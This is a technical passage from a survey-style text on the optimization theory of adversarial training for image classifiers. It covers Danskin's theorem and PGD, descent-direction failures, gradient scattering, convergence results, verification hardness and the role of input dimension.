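The loss need not be convex in θ or concave in δ. Let S*(θ) be the set of worst perturbations at θ. Then φ has a slope in every direction d, namely

$$\varphi'(\theta; d) = \max_{\delta\in S^*(\theta)} \; d\cdot\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y).$$

If there is only one worst perturbation δ*, then φ is differentiable at θ, and its gradient is ∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y). So we can compute the gradient by finding δ*, holding it fixed, and differentiating L with respect to θ.

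After a short move in weight space, the worst-case loss φ is at least as high as the loss at any perturbation that was worst before the move. The new worst perturbation may be different, but it approaches the old ones as the move gets shorter, so in the limit only the loss gradients at the old ones determine the slope of φ.

For the linear classifier with w = (0.5, −0.3, 0.2), x = (1, 1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the worst-case loss is h(wᵀx − 0.1‖w‖₁), where h is the logistic loss. Differentiating with respect to w gives h′(0.3) times (0.9, 1.1, 0.9), which matches the ordinary gradient at the worst-case input (0.9, 1.1, 0.9).

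Networks with smooth units satisfy all three conditions, but ReLU networks violate the second and third at their kinks. Mądry and colleagues argued that training almost never lands exactly on a kink.

### When the attack misses the worst perturbation

PGD may stop at a perturbation that is only a local maximum of the loss. For the earlier loss (θ − δ)², with δ between −1 and 1 and θ = 0.5, the worst perturbation is δ = −1, where the loss is 2.25. A quarter of random starts lead instead to δ = 1, where the loss is 0.25 and its slope in θ is −1. An update of size 0.1 then moves θ to 0.6, which lowers the loss at δ = 1 to 0.16 but raises the worst-case loss to 2.56.

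*Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) gives an example in which adversarial training leaves the weight unchanged. The network is a single unit, max(0, θx), trained with squared error to output 0 at the input 0. If θ is positive and the input can move by up to 1, the worst input is 1, where lowering θ would reduce the loss. But at the original input the loss has zero slope in both the input and θ, so PGD starting there does not move, and the weight is not updated.

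Mądry and colleagues defended the update by restricting the adversary to a smaller set S′ in which the perturbation found is the worst one. The update then lowers the worst-case loss over S′. In the first example, S′ could be the interval from 0.5 to 1, and the update lowers the worst-case loss over that interval but raises it over all of S.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that Danskin's theorem doesn't strictly apply because PGD solves the inner problem only approximately, but that the method works well in practice. The comparison with exact solvers on small networks is somewhat reassuring, since attacks usually came within a few percent of the optimum. But that comparison measured distances to the nearest adversarial example, and two perturbations that are almost equally harmful can still produce very different gradients with respect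 to the weights.

### When several perturbations tie

Suppose there are two weights, u and v, and the loss is u + 2δv, where the perturbation δ is between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is u + 2|v|, the larger of u − 2v and u + 2v. At v = 0 every perturbation gives the same loss, so all of them are worst perturbations, and the gradient with respect to (u, v) at δ is (1, 2δ).

If the attack returns δ = −1, the gradient is (1, −2). A step of size t against it lowers u by t and raises v to 2t, so the worst-case loss rises by −t + 4t = 3t. A step against (1, 0), the gradient at δ = 0, lowers the worst-case loss by t. The step lowers this loss only if δ is between −¼ and ¼.

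Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary of Danskin's theorem that stepping against a nonzero gradient at any single worst-case perturbation lowers the worst-case loss. They showed that the worst-case loss rises in the direction of the gradient and concluded that it falls in the opposite direction. This inference holds for differentiable functions, but Danskin's theorem gives only one-sided slopes. In one counterexample, the worst-case loss rises at rate 5 along (1, −2) and at rate 3 along the opposite direction, (−1, 2).

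*Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample to the corollary. Cevher's lecture course *Mathematics of Data* (2023) uses an even simpler one, the loss θδ, whose worst case over δ is |θ|. At θ = 0 the gradient for δ = 1 is 1, but no direction decreases the worst-case loss because θ = 0 is already its minimum.

To fix the update, Latorre and colleagues propose Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several worst perturbations and looks for a direction that lowers the loss at all of them. The steepest such direction is the negative of the shortest weighted average of their gradients. For the gradients (1, −2) and (1, 2), the shortest average is (1, 0), the step that worked above. If the shortest average is zero, no direction lowers the worst-case loss to first order. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion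 of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes how to adapt DDi to language tasks.

On CIFAR10, DDi raised robustness faster than PGD early in training and was more stable. The networks in this comparison had smooth units and no batch normalization, a common layer that rescales each unit's values using their mean and spread over the batch. PGD still worked better for networks with ReLUs and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. With ten perturbations per image and 7 PGD steps for each, DDi would also need about 80 gradient computations per batch, compared with 8 for PGD.

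Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, remarks that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice, and the example suggests why. If training starts at u = v = 0 with a step size of 0.1, and the attack returns δ = −1 whenever there is a tie, the worst-case loss goes from 0 to 0.3, −0.2, 0.1 and −0.4. Every other step raises the loss, but over two steps it falls by 0.2, the same amount as with two steps against (1, 0).

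### Gradient scattering

Exact ties for the worst perturbation are rare, but near a tie a small change in the weights can replace the worst perturbation with a distant one, making the gradient jump. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, call this gradient scattering. They illustrate it with the loss log(1 + e^{θx}) at x = 1. The adversary raises the input to 1 + ε when θ is positive and lowers it to 1 − ε when θ is negative, so the slope of the worst-case loss jumps from (1 − ε)/2 to (1 + ε)/2 as θ increases through 0. With ε = 0.6 it jumps from 0.2 to 0.8, and with ε = 1.2 from −0.1 to 1.1.

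To bound such jumps in general, Liu and colleagues assume that the gradient ∇_θL changes at a rate of at most L_θθ as the weights move and at most L_θx as the input moves. They prove that the gradients of the average worst-case loss, which we can call φ̄, satisfy

$$\lVert\nabla\bar\varphi(\theta_1)-\nabla\bar\varphi(\theta_2)\rVert \;\le\; L_{\theta\theta}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert + 2\varepsilon L_{\theta x}.$$

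The proof bounds the difference between the two gradients in two steps. Changing the weights while keeping the perturbation fixed gives the first term. Changing the perturbation while keeping the weights fixed gives the second, because two points of S are at most 2ε apart. Without an adversary, the second term is zero, so nearby weights have nearly equal gradients. The bound doesn't guarantee this in adversarial training, because it remains at least 2εL_θx however close the two weight settings are.

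The bound can be exact. In the earlier example, the slope of the worst-case loss (1 + |θ|)² jumps by 4, from −2 to 2, at θ = 0. This equals the bound 2εL_θx, since ε = 1 and L_θx = 2. For an average over many examples, a jump of this size requires all the worst perturbations to switch at once. If the perturbation switches for only one of 50,000 training images, the average gradient jumps by at most 2εL_θx/50,000.

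### What remains of the convergence guarantee

The earlier argument that gradient descent reaches a stationary point fails when the gradient can jump. Liu and colleagues derive a weaker result for stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, which estimates each gradient from a random batch. In the long run, gradients larger than γεL_θx occur in at most a fraction 4/(γ − 2)² of the steps, or about 6% for γ = 10. They print the smaller value 4/(γ² − 2γ + 4), which does not follow from the preceding line of their proof. The proof also replaces the average size of the noisy gradients with the size of their average, which is usually smaller, so the result is closer to a heuristic than a theorem.

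An upper bound on the gradient norm that does not go to zero doesn't prove that training fails to converge. For example, the slope of |θ| has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum, so the gradient stays at size 1 even as a method approaches the minimum.

Stochastic gradient methods still have a convergence guarantee when the worst-case loss has kinks. If ∇_θL changes at a rate of at most L_θθ, then adding (L_θθ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss makes it convex in θ at each fixed perturbation. A maximum of convex functions is convex, so the worst-case loss plus this term is convex too. Its kinks can therefore only point downwards, like the kink of |θ|. Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved in 2019 that, on functions that become convex when such a term is added, stochastic gradient methods come close to an approximate stationary point, with an error of order T^(−1/4) after T steps. This is the same order as for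 stochastic gradient descent on smooth non-convex functions. The guarantee assumes that gradients are taken at the true worst perturbations, so PGD's failures to find them threaten it more than the kinks do.

Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that adversarial training may not converge, even for a linear classifier, if the classifier and the adversary take turns choosing their best responses. The game in their model nevertheless has a unique equilibrium, which is robust. The full best responses cause the failure, since the worst-case loss of a linear classifier is convex and small gradient steps of decreasing size would approach its minimum.

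*AT-Field* (2026) makes the broader claim that minimizing the training loss may not converge, because samples in different batches can pull the weights in cycles. This would qualify Mądry and colleagues' observation that the training loss falls steadily, though a loss can fall for most of training and still not settle. On a smooth loss, gradient descent with small steps on the full training set cannot cycle, so any cycles must come from updating on one batch at a time or from steps that are too long.

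### Slow starts and sharp minima

Liu and colleagues measured how ε affects training on MNIST and CIFAR10, using PGD to estimate the worst-case loss. During the first 2,000 updates on CIFAR10, a larger ε led to smaller gradients, and the weights moved less from their starting values. Robust training error also fell more slowly.

The earlier network with two hidden units shows how this can happen. With weights (t, t) and (−t, −t), its worst-case loss is 1 − (1 − ε)t². The slope near t = 0 is proportional to 1 − ε, so a stronger adversary makes the region around zero flatter. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent needs 81 steps to raise t from 0.01 to 0.5 if ε = 0, 107 if ε = 0.25, and 785 if ε = 0.9.

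A large enough perturbation budget ε can also make the constant classifier optimal. Liu and colleagues prove this for linear classifiers, and the loss log(1 + e^{θx}) gives a simple example. With ε = 0.6, the left and right slopes of the adversarial loss at θ = 0 are both positive, so gradient descent decreases θ. With ε = 1.2, the left slope is negative and the right slope is positive, so θ = 0 is the minimum. Deep networks can also get stuck if every ReLU in one layer is off for every training example, because the output then no longer depends on the input and no gradient reaches the earlier layers. This happened mainly in narrow networks with large ε.

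During the last 2,000 updates the effect reversed, and gradients were larger for larger ε. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign of scattering, meaning that the weights were still bouncing around. The evidence is ambiguous because they measured gradients on small batches. Ordinary training drives the loss on almost every example close to zero, so their individual gradients vanish. Adversarial training leaves a higher loss, so batch gradients would stay large and noisy even at a smooth stationary point.

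The sharpness of the loss surface can be measured by the largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. A large eigenvalue means that the slope changes quickly in some direction. Estimates of the 20 largest eigenvalues grew consistently with ε. The overall scale of the loss cannot explain this growth, since at randomly sampled weights the average CIFAR10 loss was 2.3034 with no adversary and 2.3071 with ε = 8/255.

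Part of the increase in curvature may arise simply because attacks lower the margin, rather than because perturbations jump. The second derivative of the logistic loss is about 0.045 at a margin of 3 and 0.197 at a margin of 1, so an attack that lowers the margin from 3 to 1 raises the curvature more than fourfold, without any kink. Liu and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression on separable data, with the size of the weights held fixed.

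Liu and colleagues tested this more directly by moving the trained weights a short distance in two opposite directions, attacking both networks, and comparing the perturbations. For a random direction, the two perturbations were very similar and the robust error stayed the same. Along the direction of greatest curvature, the perturbations became much less similar and the error rose sharply. So moving the weights in some directions does change the worst perturbation substantially, although comparing two separate points cannot show whether it changes gradually or jumps.

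Sharpness also does not reliably predict how well a network will do on new data. Doubling the first-layer weights of a ReLU network with one hidden layer and halving the second-layer weights leaves its outputs unchanged, but makes the curvature of the loss along the second-layer weights four times as large.

Liu and colleagues also trained curves between pairs of networks and found that the loss along them was no longer flat when ε was large. They did not first match the two networks' hidden units, a step that greatly reduced such barriers in the CIFAR100 experiments described earlier.

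### Raising ε gradually

If a large ε hinders training mainly at the start, training can begin with a small one. Liu and colleagues tested a linear and a cosine schedule that start at ε = 0 and rise to the target value. The linear schedule reaches the target halfway through training and then stays there. For CIFAR10, they used a periodic version that restarted both ε and the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) after 100 and 150 of the 200 passes through the data. They saved the network at the end of each of the three periods and combined the saved networks' predictions.

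For each setting, the table gives the error under the strongest of five attacks, with ε = 0.4 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR10.

| Network | Constant ε | Cosine | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 19.58% | 16.78% | 17.05% |
| CIFAR10, VGG | 58.65% | 58.88% | 58.39% |
| CIFAR10, VGG, three combined | 56.56% | 55.80% | 55.63% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 57.26% | 56.16% | 55.69% |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18, three combined | 50.98% | 50.54% | 50.68% |

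Gradual schedules helped most on MNIST, where they lowered the error by about 3 points. On CIFAR10 they lowered it by at most 1.6 points, and the cosine schedule made the single VGG slightly worse, although Liu and colleagues describe their schedules as better in all cases. Combining three networks reduced the ResNet18 error by 5 to 6 points whether ε was constant or followed a schedule, but prediction with three networks takes three times as much computation.

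Small networks benefited most clearly. On MNIST, the two narrowest LeNets failed to train with a constant ε of 0.4 but reached competitive results with either schedule for gradually increasing ε. Robust weights therefore existed for these networks, but training with a constant ε did not reach them because of where it started. Gradually raising the learning rate instead of ε did not have the same effect.

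On MNIST with the constant schedule, a gradient-free attack found errors on 19.58% of images, compared with 8.58% for the PGD attack used in training. This suggests some gradient masking, so the PGD estimates of the worst-case loss for these networks may be too low.

### How the shape of the perturbation set matters

Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021) point out in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training* that the bound of Liu and colleagues allows the worst perturbation to move anywhere in S after even the smallest change in the weights. If the perturbation instead moves at a rate of at most C as the weights change, the gradient of the worst-case loss changes at a rate of at most L_θθ + C·L_θx, and the bound no longer has a constant term.

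For linear classifiers, C depends on the norm. With an ℓ₂ budget, the worst perturbation for label +1 is −εw/‖w‖, which changes smoothly with w except near w = 0. With an ℓ∞ budget, the worst perturbation is a corner of the cube and jumps to another corner when a weight changes sign. If w changes from (0.5, 0.01) to (0.5, −0.01), the ℓ₂ perturbation moves by only 0.04ε, while the ℓ∞ perturbation moves by 2ε. The ℓ∞ perturbation stays fixed as long as no weight changes sign, so the worst-case loss is then as smooth as the ordinary loss.

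For deep networks with smooth losses, Kanai and colleagues show that the perturbation changes smoothly with the weights near a local maximum in the interior of S if the loss has strictly negative curvature there. The same holds on the surface of an ℓ₂ ball under a similar condition. Their argument doesn't extend to the surface of the cube, because the ℓ∞ norm is not twice differentiable.

In both cases, C is at most L_θx/c, where c measures the curvature of the inner problem at the maximum. Kanai and colleagues infer that flattening the loss in the input, a common way to make networks robust, may make the worst-case loss less smooth in the weights. This is possible, but they only show that an upper bound grows, and flattening may also reduce L_θx.

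The analysis follows a single local maximum, but Kanai and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may switch to a different one after a weight update, and that the gradient can then jump even with an ℓ₂ budget. Such switches seem likely in trained networks, since Mądry and colleagues found many far-apart perturbations with nearly equal losses.

Kanai and colleagues then smoothed the loss with EntropySGD, an existing method that moves the weights towards an average of nearby settings, giving more emphasis to those with low loss. They prove that this makes the gradient change gradually even where the original loss has kinks. On CIFAR10, EntropySGD raised ResNet18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.0% to 49.2%, and a larger network's from 51.9% to 53.3%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, accuracy under PGD rose from 53.1% to 59.1%.

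These gains may have little to do with easier optimization. EntropySGD sped up training, but its final accuracy was lower on training images and higher on test images, so it improved generalization rather than the fit to the training data. Wu, Xia and Wang's adversarial weight perturbation, which flattens the loss by training under harmful changes to the weights, had similar effects. It reached 49.9% on CIFAR10 by itself and 50.5% with EntropySGD.

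### Convergence in very wide networks

*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) proves that adversarial training reaches a low training loss for very wide networks. If a network is wide enough, it can fit the data with only small changes to its random initial weights. For changes this small, the network's output is almost linear in the weights, and the loss at each fixed input is almost convex.

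Suppose for simplicity that it is exactly convex. At step t, the attack picks perturbations, which define a loss ℓ_t(θ). Let G be the largest size of its gradient, and let D be the distance from the initial weights to some robust weights θ*. A step of size η then changes the squared distance to θ* by at most η²G² − 2η(ℓ_t(θ_t) − ℓ_t(θ*)). If we add this up over T steps and choose η = D/(G√T), we get

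$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(\theta_t)\;\le\;\bar\varphi(\theta^*)+\frac{DG}{\sqrt T}.$$

This works for any attack, because the loss of θ* at any perturbations never exceeds its worst-case loss. Individual steps may raise the worst-case loss, and several perturbations may tie for the worst. With D = 10 and G = 1, a million steps bring the average within 0.01 of the worst-case loss of θ*.

The left-hand side is the loss against the attack used in training, so the result guarantees robustness only if that attack finds the worst perturbations. For example, the result does not rule out catastrophic overfitting.

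The width assumptions are also severe. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues noted in 2020 that Gao and colleagues' proof needs a width and running time exponential in the number of inputs, and an activation function that nobody uses in practice. They proved a similar result for ReLU networks with polynomial width and running time, assuming the training inputs are far enough apart relative to the perturbations. Practical networks are much narrower, and their weights usually move too far for the linear approximation to hold.

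Mianjy and Arora (2023) avoid the width requirement for two-layer networks by assuming linearly separable data. They also have the attack maximize the reflected loss −h(−z) = −log(1 + eᶻ) instead of h(z) = log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the margin. Both losses fall as the margin grows, so the same perturbations maximize both. But at very large margins, where the vanishing slope of h stops PGD, the reflected loss has a slope of nearly −1. This lets them prove that the inner attack converges and bound the number of training steps for any width and any initial weights.

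Outside these settings, having enough capacity doesn't ensure convergence. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* found that deep networks can fit adversarial examples even when all the labels are random, but that some adversarial training methods fail to converge on this task. It traces problems in some methods to unstable gradients.

### How precisely to solve the inner problem

To measure how close an attack has come to a maximum, Wang, Ma and colleagues proposed a criterion in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (2019). With g = ∇ₓL(θ, x + δ, y) and an ℓ∞ budget, it is

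$$c(\delta)=\max_{\delta'\in S}\,(\delta'-\delta)\cdot g=\varepsilon\lVert g\rVert_1-\delta\cdot g.$$

This is the gain from the best move within S, estimated from the current slope. The adversary's half of the definition of a stationary pair uses the same quantity. It is zero if the gradient is zero or if every coordinate with a nonzero slope is already at the best end of its range. It is also zero at every corner of the seven-clause network, although only one corner is adversarial. So it shows whether the attack has finished climbing, but not whether it has reached the right maximum.

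Wang and colleagues found that precise solutions improved robustness late in training, but early in training they were unnecessary and could reduce it. Their method therefore starts with a loose threshold for c and gradually lowers it towards zero, so that later attacks have to be more precise. Like the schedules of Liu and colleagues, this makes the adversary weaker at the start, but it limits the search instead of the perturbation set.

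They also prove convergence assuming that the loss is strongly concave in δ, meaning it curves downwards by at least some μ > 0 in every direction. A perturbation with criterion c is then within √(c/μ) of the worst one, so its weight gradient differs from the gradient at the worst one by at most L_θx√(c/μ), where L_θx bounds how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. With μ = L_θx = 1, a threshold of 0.01 on c allows an error of up to 0.1.

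Strong concavity rules out ties and misleading local maxima, and it makes the worst perturbation move smoothly with the weights. Measurements by Mądry and colleagues contradict strong concavity for trained networks. The theorem also doesn't explain why precise attacks can be harmful early in training, since its error bound always improves as c gets smaller.

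## What high input dimension adds

High input dimension can make robustness harder to achieve in several ways that are easy to confuse. An exact search has more cases to check. An adversary who may change every pixel by ε can move a network's output further if there are more pixels. A robust classifier may also need more training examples and more weights. Theorems about worst-case networks establish the cost of exact search, while the other effects depend on the data and on how training sets the weights. (For a colour image, the dimension d is three times the number of pixels.)

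### Exact search

An exact method can list a ReLU network's linear pieces, whereas checking all 2ᵈ corners of the perturbation cube is not enough. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026) analyse the exact method in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, for networks with ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n units per hidden layer.

Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on or off at a hyperplane, and n hyperplanes cut the d-dimensional input space into at most about nᵈ regions. Inside each region, the second hidden layer's units receive affine functions of the input, so they can cut the region into up to about nᵈ smaller ones. After ℓ − 1 hidden layers, there are up to about n^((ℓ−1)d) regions. A linear program finds the highest output in each region.

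A single hidden layer of 100 units can create up to 5,051 regions with two inputs and about 19 trillion with ten. With 100 or more inputs, the maximum is 2¹⁰⁰, one region for each on-off pattern of the units. For images, the number of units, rather than the number of pixels, therefore limits how many regions there are to enumerate. The input dimension d matters when there are few inputs, or when the adversary can use only a few directions. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) confines attacks on images with 3 × 224² = 150,528 values to a subspace. If the subspace has ten dimensions, the search has only ten unknowns, but an exact search may still be hard.

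Here, "easy" means fixed-parameter tractable. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable in d if some algorithm solves it in time f(d) times a fixed power of the instance's length n. The function f may grow quickly, but the power of n cannot depend on d. For n = 1,000 and d = 10, a running time of 2ᵈn² is about a billion steps, while nᵈ is 10³⁰. Some questions about ReLU networks are tractable in this sense. For example, an algorithm can decide whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives the same output for two different inputs in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a power of n.

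Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether an ℓ-layer network's output is ever positive is W[ℓ−1]-hard in the input dimension, for every ℓ ≥ 2. The classes W[1], W[2] and so on form a hierarchy, and theorists believe that each contains problems that are not fixed-parameter tractable. The defining problem for W[t] asks whether a logic circuit outputs "true" for some input with exactly k ones, where k is the parameter. The circuit has bounded depth, and no path through it passes more than t gates with three or more inputs. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] can be translated into it while keeping small parameters small. The proven lower bound therefore rises one level in the hierarchy with each added layer.

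If the exponential time hypothesis about 3SAT is true, the exponent of n must grow in proportion to d for any fixed number of layers, and in proportion to ℓ for a fixed input dimension. A better algorithm could then reduce the exponent by a constant factor but could not remove d from it, so enumeration is essentially optimal in the worst case.

### Hiding a clique in a network with few inputs

The proof starts from the problem of choosing one node of each colour in a graph with k colours, so that every two chosen nodes share an edge. Under the exponential time hypothesis, the exponent in the running time for this problem must grow in proportion to k. The usual NP-hardness proofs give the network one input for each variable in a formula, but this proof can give it only about k inputs, however large the graph is.

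A simplified version of the construction has one input x_c for each colour c:

1. Give every node its own whole number, chosen so that no two pairs of numbers have the same sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21 have this property. Setting x_c to a node's number means choosing that node.
2. For each colour, add a term to the output that is 1 when x_c is the number of a node of that colour and falls with slope 2k as x_c moves away from the nearest such number.
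3. For each edge between colours r and s, add a tent-shaped term in x_r + x_s. It is 1 at the sum of the two nodes' numbers and 0 at a distance of ½ or more.

One hidden layer of ReLUs can compute all these terms. The distinct sums prevent an edge from rewarding the wrong pair. If the nodes had the numbers 1 and 2 in one colour and 3 and 4 in another, an edge between 1 and 4 would also reward choosing 2 and 3, since both pairs sum to 5.

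Moving an input a distance t to the nearest node number raises its own term by 2kt and lowers the edge terms by at most 2(k − 1)t, since at most one tent is active for each of the other k − 1 colours. The maximum therefore occurs at some choice of nodes, and it equals k plus the largest number of edges within any such choice. After we subtract k + k(k−1)/2 − ½, the output is positive for some input exactly when the graph contains the clique. Finding ten mutually connected nodes among a thousand thus reduces to checking whether a network with ten inputs ever has a positive output.

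The theorem allows any real vector as input, but an adversary must stay in a small box. In this version, all the node choices lie in a box, and we can rescale the inputs to make that box any size, so the problem is just as hard when the input is limited to a perturbation set. Restricting an attack to a few directions therefore does not make exact search tractable for general networks.

### Why gradient attacks still run on large images

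The work in each PGD step grows only as fast as the work of evaluating the network, because PGD computes a gradient instead of listing regions. Evaluating a layer that computes Wx uses each weight in one multiplication. Passing the gradient back through the layer means multiplying it by the transpose of W, which again uses each weight once. Computing all d slopes therefore takes about as much work as one more evaluation, whatever d is. Measuring the slopes one input at a time would take 150,529 evaluations for an image with 150,528 values.

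This is why Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, could run PGD training on 256 × 256 colour images, which have 196,608 values each. Even when gradients take little compute, PGD does not certify that it has found the maximum.

### Small changes that add up

If all d weights of a linear score wᵀx have size 1/√d, the weight vector has Euclidean length 1 and the absolute weights add up to √d. An ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can therefore move the score by ε√d if the adversary matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight. For ε = 8/255, that is about 0.88 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit and about 12.2 for the 150,528 values of a 224 × 224 RGB image. Changing each value up or down by ε at random typically moves the score by only about ε, or 0.03, in any dimension, because most of the contributions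 cancel.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that, at the start of training with standard initialization, the ℓ₁ norm of a deep network's loss gradient with respect to its input grows in proportion to √d, where d is the input dimension, almost regardless of architecture. Standard initialization gives each unit's weights a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, which keeps signals at a steady scale from layer to layer. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they did not account for the weights getting smaller as the number of inputs increases.

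The theorem assumes that weights in different layers are independent with mean zero, and that every ReLU blocks half its inputs regardless of the weights. Training breaks these assumptions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also measured trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network for each combination of image size and PGD training strength.

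After ordinary training, the gradient norm still grew in proportion to √d, and larger images were easier to attack. Stronger PGD training slowed this growth and eventually stopped it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall. For a given accuracy, PGD training made the networks about equally robust at every image size. The attacks in this test changed each pixel by at most 0.08% of its range, about 40 times less than the usual limit of 8/255, so the result may not hold at that limit.

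### Enlarging an image need not make it easier to attack

A shift in the score changes the label only if it exceeds the margin, and the margin can grow with d too. Suppose we replace every pixel by a b × b block of copies and every weight w by b² copies of w/b. The weight vector keeps its Euclidean length. If we also multiply the bias by b, the unperturbed score and the largest shift the adversary can cause both grow by a factor of b, so the same images remain vulnerable.

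*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) raised this objection early. It enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplies the dimension by about 51, and found that the adversarial perturbations of a linear classifier were no less visible at the larger size.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for all classifiers. If every classifier is vulnerable at Euclidean distance ε on the original images, then every classifier is equally vulnerable at distance bε on the enlarged ones, and conversely. The distances are comparable because enlarging an image also multiplies its Euclidean length by b. Enlarging loses no robustness because a robust classifier for small images can also classify large ones if each block is averaged first. Averaging shrinks a perturbation's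 Euclidean length by at least a factor of b, so the classifier withstands perturbations b times as long as before. With an ℓ∞ budget, the same ε works for both sizes because averaging never increases the largest pixel change.

Ordinary training doesn't find this solution. In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, ordinarily trained MNIST networks became easier to fool as the images grew. For adversarially trained networks, the distance needed to fool them doubled when the images grew from 28 × 28 to 56 × 56 pixels and doubled again at 112 × 112, as the theorem predicts.

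For a fully connected first layer, the difference arises because gradient descent changes a unit's weights by multiples of the training inputs, which are constant within each block. The random differences between weights in the same block therefore keep their initial values unless a penalty on large weights shrinks them. These differences do not affect the unit's response to clean images, but an adversary can exploit them. Perturbed inputs are not constant within blocks, so adversarial training can reduce the differences.

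Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 MNIST, which has 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR10, which has 3,072. CIFAR10 was far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the greater complexity of its images. The comparison rules out dimension as the cause of the difference, but it does not isolate complexity, because the two datasets differ in many other respects.

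### Real images at different resolutions

Unlike copied pixels, the extra pixels in real high-resolution images contain new information. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, therefore shrank large images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. They trained 192 networks on three datasets, with and without defences, and measured the mean squared pixel change that let an attack succeed on 90% of correctly classified images.

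This mean squared change fell as resolution rose, even for the most robust network at each size. From 64 to 400 pixels, it fell by a factor of about 6 for photographs of food and by more than 20 for identifying which image generator had made a picture. For the food photographs, the typical change per pixel fell from about 1.8% of the pixel range to about 0.75%. The dimension grew by a factor of 39, so the mean squared change would have fallen by the same factor if the Euclidean length of the perturbation had stayed constant. It fell by less, so these networks became vulnerable more slowly than the √d rule predicts.

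The results do not show that the extra vulnerability is unavoidable. The study's adversarial training had no meaningful fixed budget, because the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. Such training may be weaker than training against a fixed perturbation set. In a similar experiment with about 80,000 ImageNet images in 12 classes, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that PGD training gave a much better balance of accuracy and robustness on the original 256 × 256 images than on shrunken ones. The two studies used different measures, and higher resolution can raise accuracy while making the correctly classified images easier to attack.

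A well-known geometric argument for inevitability does not settle the question either. Shafahi and colleagues consider images with pixel values between 0 and 1, where no point of the cube is more than U times as likely for a given class as under the uniform distribution. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, a random image from it is misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance ε with probability at least

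$$1-\frac{U\,e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

Their printed theorem mistakenly has 2π in the exponent, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected. For uniformly distributed images, U = 1, and a distance of 2 is enough to fool the classifier on all but about 3 in 10 million images. That distance is short compared with the 28 between opposite corners of the MNIST cube. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, however, the corresponding bound is negative and so guarantees nothing, even for uniform images.

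Real image classes occupy a tiny part of the cube, so U is enormous. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated the volume of a box around each class as e^(−λd). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels and 2.91 at 96 × 96. With λ = 0.80, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change exceeds about 0.25, or half the range of a typical pixel. In their experiments, attacks typically needed a mean squared change between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. Estimating the volumes required adding altered copies of the images, but even a large error in λ would not account for the difference. The researchers leave open whether the trend with resolution comes from the data or from the networks.

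### More examples

A robust classifier can also need more data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) studies a model in which the label y is +1 or −1 and the input is yθ plus independent Gaussian noise in every coordinate, where θ is an unknown vector.

Suppose every coordinate of θ is 1, d = 10,000, the noise has standard deviation 5, and ε = ½. Given one training example x with label y, a learner can use yx as its weight vector. On a new input, the margin averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is right about 99.99% of the time. But the noise gives the weights an average absolute value of about 4, so the adversary can lower the margin by about 20,000, and the classifier is almost always wrong under attack.

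If the learner averages 25 examples, the noise in each weight shrinks to 1, and the weights have an average size of 1.17. The adversary can then lower the margin by about 5,800, which leaves about 4,200, so the classifier is robust on nearly every input.

The noise must grow like the fourth root of d for one example to remain just enough for ordinary accuracy as d grows. To be robust, the learner must average a number of examples proportional to the square of the noise, and therefore to √d. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023), a set of lecture notes, gives a lower bound of a constant times √d examples for robust learning in this model.

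The result requires each new coordinate to have independent noise. Enlarging an image does not add independent noise, because the copies of a pixel share its noise, and averaging each block recovers the original problem. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are also strongly correlated, so the formula cannot be used to calculate how many photographs are needed. However, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found a related effect in trained networks, whose input gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, by an amount that grew with √d.

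### More weights

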